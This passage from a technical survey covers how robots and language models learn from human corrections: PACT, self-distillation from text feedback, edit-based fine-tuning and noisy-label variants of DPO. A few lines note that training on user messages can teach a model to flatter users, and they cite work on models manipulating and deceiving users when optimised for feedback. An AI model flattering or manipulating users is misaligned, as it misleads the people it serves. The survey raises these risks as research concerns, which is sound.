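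The improvement may not come from handling inconsistent timing. The researchers never compared consistent with inconsistent operators, and predicting a range of outcomes also helps with a common problem in reinforcement learning, where critics overestimate the value of actions. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the boxes by 13.4%, while removing a change to the training loss that is unrelated to people lowered it by 30.7%. The simulated comparison may also favour GAINS, because Zhang and colleagues used GAINS to train the program that supplied the corrective actions for the boxes and the rope.

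### Who gets the credit for a rescue?

If an attempt succeeds after a late takeover, the robot also learns to value the bad steps that made the person intervene, because the reward for success spreads back over the whole attempt. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this undeserved credit with a method called PACT.

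PACT trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. A drop in estimated progress before a takeover marks the steps that went wrong. If the critic wrongly values the robot's action above the person's at the takeover, say at 0.8 against 0.5, PACT lowers the training targets for the bad steps by a share of the 0.3 gap. That share rises from 5% at the first bad step to 100% at the last. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

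On five tasks with a real arm, PACT did better than HIL-SERL, on which it builds:

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Steps under human control during training | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |

The difference was largest on the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. In a test on one task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the credit correction and 60% without it. The correction depends on the progress model, which Liu and colleagues say may fail when a task requires repeated or backward movements. For example, a robot that pulls a plug back to realign it could be scored as losing progress.

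PACT corrects how the robot values its own mistakes, but it assumes that the person's action is always better, which was often untrue in the Q-OIL study. If the robot's action is better and the critic correctly values it more highly, PACT will treat the difference as an error and penalise any flagged steps before the takeover.

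## How are language models trained on written corrections?

A language model can often follow a correction without being trained on it. If a user writes "make it more formal", the next draft is usually more formal. But the model's parameters stay the same, so it will make the same mistake with the next user. Training on written corrections should improve the model's first drafts.

In 2022 and 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had a person comment on a model's answer, then had the model revise the answer with the comment in its prompt. They then trained the model to give good revisions in response to the original request alone. According to *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Scheurer and colleagues kept a revision if it was better than the first answer.

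This method has two weaknesses. It trains the model to copy every word of a good revision, including words unrelated to the comment. It also trains the model on text it would rarely have written without the comment, so the model gets little practice avoiding its own mistakes. Newer methods train on the model's original answer instead.

### From a stronger teacher to the same model

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the request plus the text so far, and the action is the next token.

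In on-policy distillation, a "student" model writes an answer, and a stronger "teacher" model calculates its own probability for each possible next token at every point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. As in DAgger, the student gets guidance in the situations it reaches itself. But the method needs a stronger model, which the developers of the best models do not have.

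Self-distillation from feedback uses one model in both roles:

1. The model answers a request x with a text y.
2. A person, a program or another model gives feedback f.
3. With f added to the prompt, the model scores its original answer again, token by token. It does not write a new one.
4. Training moves the probabilities without f towards the probabilities with f.

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, added up over the tokens:

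Σ KL(π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, f, y so far)).

The second distribution stays fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a professor, the model starts with "Hey", and the user replies "make it more formal". If the model has only three possible openings, the probabilities might change like this:

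| First token | Without the comment | With the comment | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| Hello | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Dear | 0.10 | 0.60 | +1.79 |

The last column is log(probability with the comment / probability without it), which replaces the advantage in the policy update. Training therefore makes "Hey" less likely and "Dear" more likely. Later in the email, a token such as "Thursday" might have a probability of 0.9 with or without the comment, so its log ratio is 0 and the comment about tone has no effect on it.

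The log ratio is like an advantage, except that it does not average to zero. Its average here, weighted by the model's current probabilities, is −0.71. As with other policy gradients, only the difference from this average matters. The log ratio for "Hello" is above the average, so "Hello" becomes more likely at first, even though its target probability is slightly below its current one.

The prompt also has to make clear what the comment is for. "Make it more formal" is more likely to follow an informal email than a formal one, so a model that guessed which email came before the comment would raise the probability of informal words like "Hey". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by telling the model to use the comment to guide its answer.

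### Learning from error messages

Programs are a convenient source of feedback because they can test thousands of answers. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used automated feedback to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 131 contest problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, with no comments from people. If the model had solved the problem in another attempt, the prompt for re-scoring also included that solution.

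The main comparison was with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. If every answer fails, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing, even though an error message could show what went wrong.

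The model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after self-distillation. Self-distillation reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The researchers also trained the model on successful new answers that it wrote with the feedback in its prompt, which is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method. This method solved 42.7% of the problems and required twice as many generated answers per training step as self-distillation.

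The researchers based the feedback on a random half of each problem's tests and the final score on all of them. They appear to have used the same problems for training and evaluation, so the result does not show how well the model would do on new problems. The scores still allow a fair comparison between training methods, but not with models that were never trained on these problems.

Part of the improvement came from the extra information and part from the separate signal for each token. When the researchers averaged the signal over each answer, self-distillation still beat GRPO, but by less. Accuracy also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 training steps, it was 39.9% with program output alone, 42.6% with the model's own earlier solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the prompt lowered that last figure to 44.5%, because the model then stayed too close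 to that attempt.

In science and tool-use tasks, the only feedback was a correct answer from the model's other attempts. Averaged over two models and five tasks, self-distillation scored about 70% and GRPO scored 67%. The largest gain was in chemistry, where one model scored 80.0% with self-distillation and 57.5% with GRPO. In biology, GRPO scored about three points higher with both models.

### Learning from another model's comments

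When people use the model, it can often still get error messages by running its own code, but it usually can't get comments from a person. Song and colleagues therefore measured how good its first answer was without any comment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with comments from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that stood in for a human critic.

The researchers first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations in which the model answered, received a comment and revised its answer. This improved the revisions but did little for first answers on most tasks, because the model had learned to use comments rather than to answer well without them.

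They then tested two remedies. RLTF-SD (RL from Text Feedback with Self Distillation) trains the model to give the revised answer straight away, weighted by an advantage. RLTF-FM (Feedback Modeling) keeps the ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the model to predict the comment. This teaches the model to recognise mistakes without showing it a better answer, and lets it criticise and revise its own work later.

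In RLTF-SD, Song and colleagues weight each revision by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose a quarter of the first answers to a question are right and all the revisions are. Each revision then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the algorithm subtracted the average reward of the revisions, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the model wouldn't change. With the same first answers, a failed revision would have an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, whereas the early recipe discards failed revisions.

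In principle, the algorithm should also adjust for the model having seen the comment when it wrote the revision. To do this, it would multiply each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the comment to its probability with it. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the comment, the ratio is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Other revisions can have enormous ratios, which makes training unstable. Leaving out the adjustment introduces some bias but worked better.

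The table shows the quality of first answers after training. The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last is a score out of 10 for creative writing.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, answer and revision | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles about who is lying | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
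| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Creative writing (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were large for two of the puzzles and for creative writing, but much smaller for maths. RLTF-SD did worse when the researchers replaced the comments with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

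The comments came from a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may be due to that model's greater knowledge. People's comments might be less accurate, less detailed or harder for a small model to use.

### Learning from what users write next

Kleine Buening and colleagues used real people's messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They started with a filtered set of 14,000 conversations in which users often complained, corrected an answer or asked for a revision. This gave about 50,000 examples, each containing a request, an answer and the user's next message, which served as feedback.

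Nobody had labelled the users' messages as feedback. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only" after the answer "YES, water is wet", training makes the model less likely to add "water is wet". If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as the product of 27 and 4, the log ratios stay close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

The next table shows benchmark scores for two models. The researchers trained both on the filtered conversations, and also trained the larger one on a random sample of the same size.

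| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | Filtered | Random | Qwen3-4B before | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

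Most of the gains are modest, and both the smaller model and the random sample led to slightly worse results in maths and coding. But the data cost nothing extra to collect, and the improvement did not come from copying the answers in the conversations, since training Qwen3-4B to copy them lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Two things make this evidence less direct. The model learned from feedback on other models' answers, not its own. People provided that feedback, but in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, models judged whether the new answers were better.

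The researchers also used simulated users to test whether a model can adapt to one user. In one test, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted short, casual answers for beginners, and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, it rated the trained Qwen3-4B above the original in more than 85% of cases. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, Qwen3-4B adapted again.

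The method cannot distinguish a useful correction from an attempt to make the model less safe. Users may also teach the model to flatter them.

### When the correction does not fit the answer

A correct solution can be poor feedback. Suppose a model writes "so x = 4" and the solution in its prompt reads "hence the value of x is 4". The solution's wording makes "so" less likely, even though the step was right.

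In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. When the prompt included a full reference solution, the log ratios were negative across almost the whole answer, even when the answer was correct. The training signal mixed real mistakes with differences in style.

A larger model, QwQ-32B, therefore wrote a critique that followed the answer step by step. It copied correct steps word for word and replaced wrong ones, staying as close as possible to the original reasoning. The log ratios were then positive for correct steps and sharply negative around the error. The copying was essential because if the critique only marked a step as correct, without repeating it, the tokens in that step still became less likely.

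| Training method | Average accuracy | Problems solved by majority vote of 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Self-distillation with a reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| Self-distillation with a step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

With only 30 test problems, the critique's advantage over the reference solution could partly be luck. Kara and Ersoy also chose the best point in training separately for each measure, using the same 30 problems. The token-by-token evidence is more convincing than the scores because it shows why a reference solution causes trouble. But writing critiques like these would be a lot of work for a person, who would have to copy out every correct step.

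### When the teacher follows the mistake

Ordinary on-policy distillation has a related problem. A teacher that can solve a question from scratch may still fail when it has to continue from a student's mistake.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well a teacher model, Qwen3-4B, could continue from wrong answers written by a student model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers took 85 wrong answers to questions that the teacher usually solved and had the teacher continue from different points. It succeeded 82% of the time from the beginning but only 29% of the time from near the end of the student's answer, where 35% of its continuations ended in the same wrong answer as the student's. When the teacher continued from correct answers, it succeeded at least 93% of the time, so the length of the text did not cause the drop.

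But the teacher could still identify errors. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, even in answers from which it rarely recovered. The researchers used this ability in a method called CriticOPD:

1. The teacher receives the student's wrong answer and the correct final result, and lists the errors with short fixes.
2. The student keeps its text up to and including the last error, then writes a new ending with the critique in its prompt.
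3. The teacher scores the new ending, also with the critique in its prompt.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities, without the critique, towards the teacher's.

Three quarters of the way through the rewritten part, the teacher succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 14% at the same point in the original answer. The student averaged 54.7% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.1% under ordinary on-policy distillation. A smaller student averaged 38.9%, compared with 34.8%.

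Tests that changed one part at a time suggest that most of the gain did not depend on the details of the critique. Replacing the critique and the correct result with generic feedback lowered the average by only 1.5 points, so about two thirds of the gain remained. The student may have benefited mostly from practising how to recover after a mistake. Showing it only the correct result lowered the average by 5.9 points, to below that of ordinary distillation. The student probably learned to state the result without working it out.

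### Can the model use the comment?

Self-distillation relies on the model understanding the feedback. In Hübotter and colleagues' tests, it helped large models much more than small ones, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with it than with GRPO. Adding GRPO's advantage estimates to the log ratios helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

A developer can estimate how much a model will improve from training on feedback by first comparing its accuracy with and without that feedback in its prompt. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (He, Sieber and Saponati, 2026) found that this gap predicted how much a model would improve on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. The paper tested six kinds of prompt with Qwen3-8B, including general advice, program output and solutions from other attempts, and a fitted line explained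 95% of the variation in improvement. The same pattern held across four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

For Qwen3-8B, a gap of 10 percentage points predicted an improvement of about 15 points. The student can gain more than the original gap because the teacher is the same model and also improves during training. But for Olmo-3-7B, the same gap predicted an improvement of only 7 points. A developer who wants to predict the size of the improvement, and not just roughly rank prompts, therefore needs some training runs with the same model first. The line for Olmo also appears to be fitted to only three data points, since that number would give the published correlation of 0.998 with a p-value of 0.043.

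If the gap is small, another option is to train the model to use feedback better. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, alternate between two kinds of update. The first trains the model, with feedback in its prompt, to make successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely. The second trains the model to match these improved probabilities without feedback in its prompt. This worked better than ordinary self-distillation on science and programming tasks. But plain reinforcement learning worked best on difficult maths and with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions.

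### Keeping self-distillation stable

Because the teacher and the student are the same model, errors can reinforce each other. When Hübotter and colleagues updated the teacher fully after every step, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Keeping the original model as the teacher gave 48.8%, and letting the teacher change slowly gave 49.3% or 50.6%, depending on the method. Most of the improvement over the fully updated teacher therefore came from keeping the teacher stable.

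Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs*, address two other causes of collapse. Their method, FIRE, uses feedback only for wrong answers. For correct ones, it simply makes the answer more likely, since the model has nothing to revise. It also limits the size of the update for each token to

√(1 − Σ p²),

where the sum is over the student's probabilities for all possible tokens. High learning rates reduce the limit further. For the three openings of the email, the limit is √(1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01) = 0.73. The comment about formality asks for an update of size 0.50, so FIRE leaves it unchanged.

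If the update is too large, FIRE removes each part of the feedback in turn to find the most influential one, then reduces its influence. This can limit the harm from one misleading remark in a long comment, but it can also weaken a remark that is influential because it is right. Lee and colleagues report more stable training, but the method only controls how strongly the model reacts to feedback and doesn't check whether the feedback is true.

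### Does the model stop checking its work?

A model that can see the solution has little reason to write "wait, let me check that". If it is trained to write just as confidently without the solution, it may also stop checking when it doesn't know the answer. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) mentions a study in which detailed information in the teacher's prompt made the model express less uncertainty, which improved its results on familiar tasks but worsened them on unfamiliar ones.

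Hübotter and colleagues present shorter answers as an advantage of self-distillation. On science and tool-use tasks, their self-distilled models wrote answers that were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while the self-distilled model got it right in 764 tokens. The extra text clearly didn't help there, but shorter answers could also mean that the model has lost checks it needs on other problems, and one example isn't enough to tell whether it has.

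Training on programming lowered the average score on four unrelated tests from 43.5 to 42.4 with self-distillation and to 41.8 with GRPO, a slightly larger drop. None of these tests measured whether the model still checks its work.

### Learning preferences from edits

Users also correct a model by editing its text before they use it, without explaining their changes. Researchers often measure how much work a user had to do by the edit distance, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's text into the user's version. If each word is one token, changing "Hey Sam" to "Dear Dr Lee" takes two replacements and one addition, so the edit distance is three.

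*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, an approach that uses edits to write a description of what the user wants. After a substantial edit, an algorithm called CIPHER prompts the language model to describe the preference behind it, for example "formal greeting, short sentences". For a new request, CIPHER looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier requests and adds a summary of them to the prompt. CIPHER does not change the model's parameters, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

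The researchers tested CIPHER for 200 rounds with GPT-4 as both the writing assistant and the user. The simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document but never stated these preferences. Compared with an assistant that did not learn, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by about a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. An assistant that was given the user's preferences still needed far less editing, with a total edit distance of 6,573 for summaries compared with 32,974 for CIPHER's best version. For summaries, learning one description of the user's preferences for all documents was worse than learning nothing.

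In a small test, seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, each with one from CIPHER and one from the best alternative method. A majority preferred CIPHER's summary in 11 of the pairs. Three other people edited CIPHER's summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER would infer people's own preferences.

CIPHER also treats a text with few or no edits as evidence that its description of the user's preferences was right. The simulated user checked every text against its preferences, but a busy person may leave an email unedited because it is good enough.

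### A target, a preference pair or a cost

Developers can also use edits to change the model's parameters. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to do this. Let x be the request, y the model's text and y′ the user's edited version.

- As a target, the edit is the text the model should have written. Training maximises log π(y′ | x).
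- As a preference pair, it shows only that y′ is better than y. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula with β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) as the reward of each text, where π₀ is the original model and β is a constant. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model.
- As a cost, the edit distance shows how much work y caused. A second model learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning looks for texts with a low one.

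Using edited texts as training targets works best if users fix every problem. In Misra and colleagues' analysis, γ is the smallest probability that a user turns a text into the best possible one. A model that copies the edits perfectly is at most 1 − γ times as far from ideal behaviour as the original model. At most 10% of the original distance therefore remains if γ is 0.9, but up to 90% may remain if users usually fix only one or two problems and γ is 0.1.

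In a preference pair, the edited text only has to be better than the model's, not ideal. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker et al., 2024) relies on this, and the original coactive learning had the same requirement. But a pair doesn't show how much better the edited text is, or what a still better text would look like.

Training on the number of edits can be misleading because the effort a correction takes is not the same as its importance. Adding a missing "not" takes one edit but may reverse the meaning of an email, while a harmless change of tone may take thirty. Misra and colleagues include this method in their theory but did not test it because it was difficult to implement.

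They tested the other two with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant and Qwen3-32B as a simulated user. "Thorough" users in the training data fixed everything they disliked, while "partial" users fixed only some of it. The final test always used a thorough user. The table shows the edit distance divided by the length of the assistant's text, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
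|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as targets | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, partial edits made targets much less useful for summaries, and preference pairs did better than targets in both tasks when the edits were partial. But with thorough edits, training on preference pairs produced worse summaries than no training. Models trained on pairs tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring the edits.

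Combining both kinds of training worked far better for summaries, probably because the targets kept the model close to normal text while it learned from the pairs what to avoid. For emails with partial edits, preference pairs alone did best. With the last method in the table, a developer doesn't have to choose in advance. The method tries each trained model on real requests and increasingly uses the one whose texts need the fewest edits. It was never the best option in this test, but its largest shortfall was about the same as with the combined loss and much smaller than with either single method.

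## Which lessons carry over to language models?

Self-distillation and learning from edits were built for text, but policy shaping, directional corrections and the interpretation of praise as an advantage come from work on games and robots. How closely the formulas from that work match those of a language-model method doesn't determine how well the ideas will work on language models, so the mathematics and the experiments need to be checked separately.

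### A formula that policy shaping and RLHF share

Advise, the policy-shaping algorithm, multiplies the agent's own policy by a weight for each action. Griffith and colleagues write the weight as a power of C / (1−C), but an exponential is equivalent:

π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) × exp(Δ log(C / (1−C))).

Here π_R is the policy learned from reward, Δ is the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs", and C is the teacher's consistency.

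RLHF arrives at the same form from another direction. Its last step looks for a policy π that earns a high reward r(x, y) for responses y to a request x, without moving far from the starting model π₀. It maximises

average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the price of moving away. Since r = β log exp(r/β), this is the same as maximising

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*), with π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

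Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, and the remaining term is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from this solution. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

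| Policy shaping | RLHF |
|---|---|
| State s | Request x |
| Action a | Whole response y |
| Policy learned from reward, π_R | Starting model, π₀ |
| Δ log(C / (1−C)) | r / β |

The model begins emails to a professor with "Hey" 60% of the time, "Hello" 30% and "Dear" 10%. If a teacher with C = 0.8 gives "Dear" two more "rights" than "wrongs", its weight is multiplied by 16, which changes the probabilities to 24% for "Hey", 12% for "Hello" and 64% for "Dear". With β = 1, a reward model that scores "Dear" 2.77 points above the other two leads to the same probabilities.

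### Where the match ends

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state. This was already demanding in a small version of Frogger, and it is impractical for text. If a model has only two plausible words at each of 200 points, it can write about 10⁶⁰ different responses, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. RLHF therefore needs a reward model to generalize from judgments of similar texts. This adds a risk that a table of counts doesn't have, because a language model can learn to exploit the reward model's scoring errors, as Korbak and colleagues note.

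The exponent in Advise also grows with certainty, while the reward difference in a Bradley-Terry model reflects how strongly people prefer one response. If 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward difference of log 4 = 1.39 from either 5 comparisons or 500. With C = 0.8, Advise multiplies the weight of an action by 4³ = 64 after four "rights" and one "wrong", and by 4³⁰⁰ after 400 "rights" and 100 "wrongs".

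The constant β can blur this difference. If the reward difference is log(C / (1−C)), then exp(r/β) equals (C / (1−C)) to the power 1/β, so 1/β takes the place of Δ. In the example of the shared coffee robot, six of the ten people want the detour. RLHF would multiply the odds of the detour by 1.5 with β = 1, and by about 3,300 with β = 0.05, the same as 20 net labels in Advise. A developer who lowers β and trains to the optimum therefore makes the model almost certain to choose the option a small majority prefers, without collecting any more opinions.

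The starting points also differ. π_R estimates how likely each action is to be the best one, but π₀ only describes how often the model would write each text. A stock phrase therefore starts with a higher probability just because it is common.

### Does C have a counterpart in preference training?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats every label as correct. The usual parameter for noisy labels is the flip rate ε = 1 − C, the chance that a label is reversed.

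Let m be the margin by which the model currently favours the response that the annotator chose, measured in DPO's implicit rewards. The size of DPO's update for that pair is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). This never reaches zero, so if nothing in the data contradicts the label, DPO can keep widening the margin. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare it with two corrections:

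- Conservative DPO (cDPO) trains on a mixture of the label and its opposite, which lowers the update to 1/(1 + eᵐ) − ε.
- Robust DPO (rDPO) changes the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on correct labels. This raises the update to 1/(1 + eᵐ) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

Setting cDPO's update to zero gives m = log((1−ε)/ε) = log(C / (1−C)). That is exactly the weight Advise gives to one label, so the match is a mathematical identity for a pair with a single label. With C = 0.8, the updates are:

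| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

rDPO pushes harder in the direction of every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on the correct labels to outnumber them. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs when they are all correct. That is 2.8 times as many at C = 0.8 and 100 times as many at C = 0.55.

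Although cDPO is equivalent to Advise, it did worse than ordinary DPO in an experiment with noisy labels. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the preference labels. The average score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with cDPO.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) found the same order with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 20,000 comparisons. Luo and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO and their own RW-DPO, which judge each label by how far the partly trained model disagrees with it instead of using one flip rate for all labels. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of a model trained by DPO on unflipped labels.

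| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, so its advantage must come mostly from something other than repairing wrong labels. RW-DPO's corrections were more accurate, with 26–51% of the total correction falling on flipped labels, but the final results were about the same.

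A single label also gives little evidence of whether it is correct. Suppose an algorithm knows the true reward difference d between two responses, and the label is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues prove that even the best test for a flip is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. Flips are therefore hardest to detect when the two responses are almost equally good, though those flips presumably matter least.

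### Unreliable annotators or different tastes?

Many labels from one person say more about that person than one label says about itself. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a separate reliability η for each annotator, which makes η the closest counterpart of C. If the model currently gives probability p to the annotator's choice being better, the chance that the label is correct is

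w = pη / (pη + (1−p)(1−η)).

If the model gives A a 70% probability of being better and the annotator picks B, the probability w that the label is correct depends on η, the annotator's estimated reliability. It is 79% if η = 0.9, but only 39% if η = 0.6. RE-PO trains on the label with weight w and on its opposite with weight 1 − w. It then moves η towards the average w of that annotator's labels, and repeats.

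On a dataset with 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1%, and that of a smaller Mistral model from 28.8% to 31.8%. But the Mistral model gained more, 7 points, on another dataset where Cao and colleagues had to treat all the labels as coming from one annotator. The method evidently helps, but these tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from knowing who gave which label.

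RE-PO assumes that every comparison has one right answer. So does *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), although it notes that annotators disagree most on controversial or subjective topics. Both methods will treat someone with unusual but consistent taste as unreliable. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses properties of the responses, such as their length, to predict the chance that a preference was flipped. That could correct for annotators who carelessly pick the longer answer, but it could also override the choices of people who want more detail.

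Agreement rates can't show whether annotators are making mistakes or have different preferences. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Two independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree 68% of the time. Two people drawn at random from a population in which 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B also agree 68% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake.

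### Is a thumbs-up an advantage?

Actor-critic COACH treats praise as an advantage. DPO contains an advantage too, though not in the person's feedback. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

DPO uses the left side as its reward. On the right, β log Z(x) is the highest value the training objective can reach for this request, so it acts as the value of the state. Subtracting it from the reward gives an advantage. In the email example, with β = 1, "Dear" has a reward of 2.77 and an advantage of 1.86, while "Hey" has a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.92.

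Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022) that people's comparisons also work this way. In their regret-based model, people compare how far each piece of behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour. Suppose one clip shows the coffee robot starting towards the laptop and another shows it starting to go around it. Neither clip contains a spill or a delivery, so both have the same reward, but most people would prefer the second. In a simple driving game, the regret-based model predicted people's preferences better than a model based on the sum of rewards.

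This makes no difference for ordinary RLHF. If a whole response counts as one action, its regret is the best possible reward minus its own reward. When an annotator compares two responses to the same request, the best possible reward cancels, and both models predict the same preference. Their predictions differ only when people compare parts of a longer process, such as the first ten steps of an AI agent's work on a programming task.

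A thumbs-up rates a single response, so the algorithm needs something to compare that response with. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, trains on single good/bad labels. It compares the labelled response's log-ratio, log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), with an estimate of KL(π ‖ π₀), the average log-ratio over the model's own responses. A "good" label pushes the response's log-ratio above this average, and a "bad" label pushes it below. The log-ratio minus this average is an advantage under the current policy, except that KTO averages over many requests instead of one.

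Language models can be trained on single labels. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, cite the KTO paper as finding that splitting comparisons into good and bad examples gave results comparable to or better than DPO. But KTO takes only a plus or a minus from the person, so its success isn't evidence about whether people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behave like advantages. An experiment like the one with the virtual dog could test this by having users rate the same response after a run of better or worse ones. If users' standards rise as responses improve, a thumbs-up collected for an older model will overrate the same answer today.

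### What does "shorter" point to?

"Further left" has an obvious meaning for a robot arm because its action is a position. Comments on text have no such ready-made scale. "Shorter" at least refers to something countable, but "less formal" could affect the greeting, the grammar and the choice of jokes.

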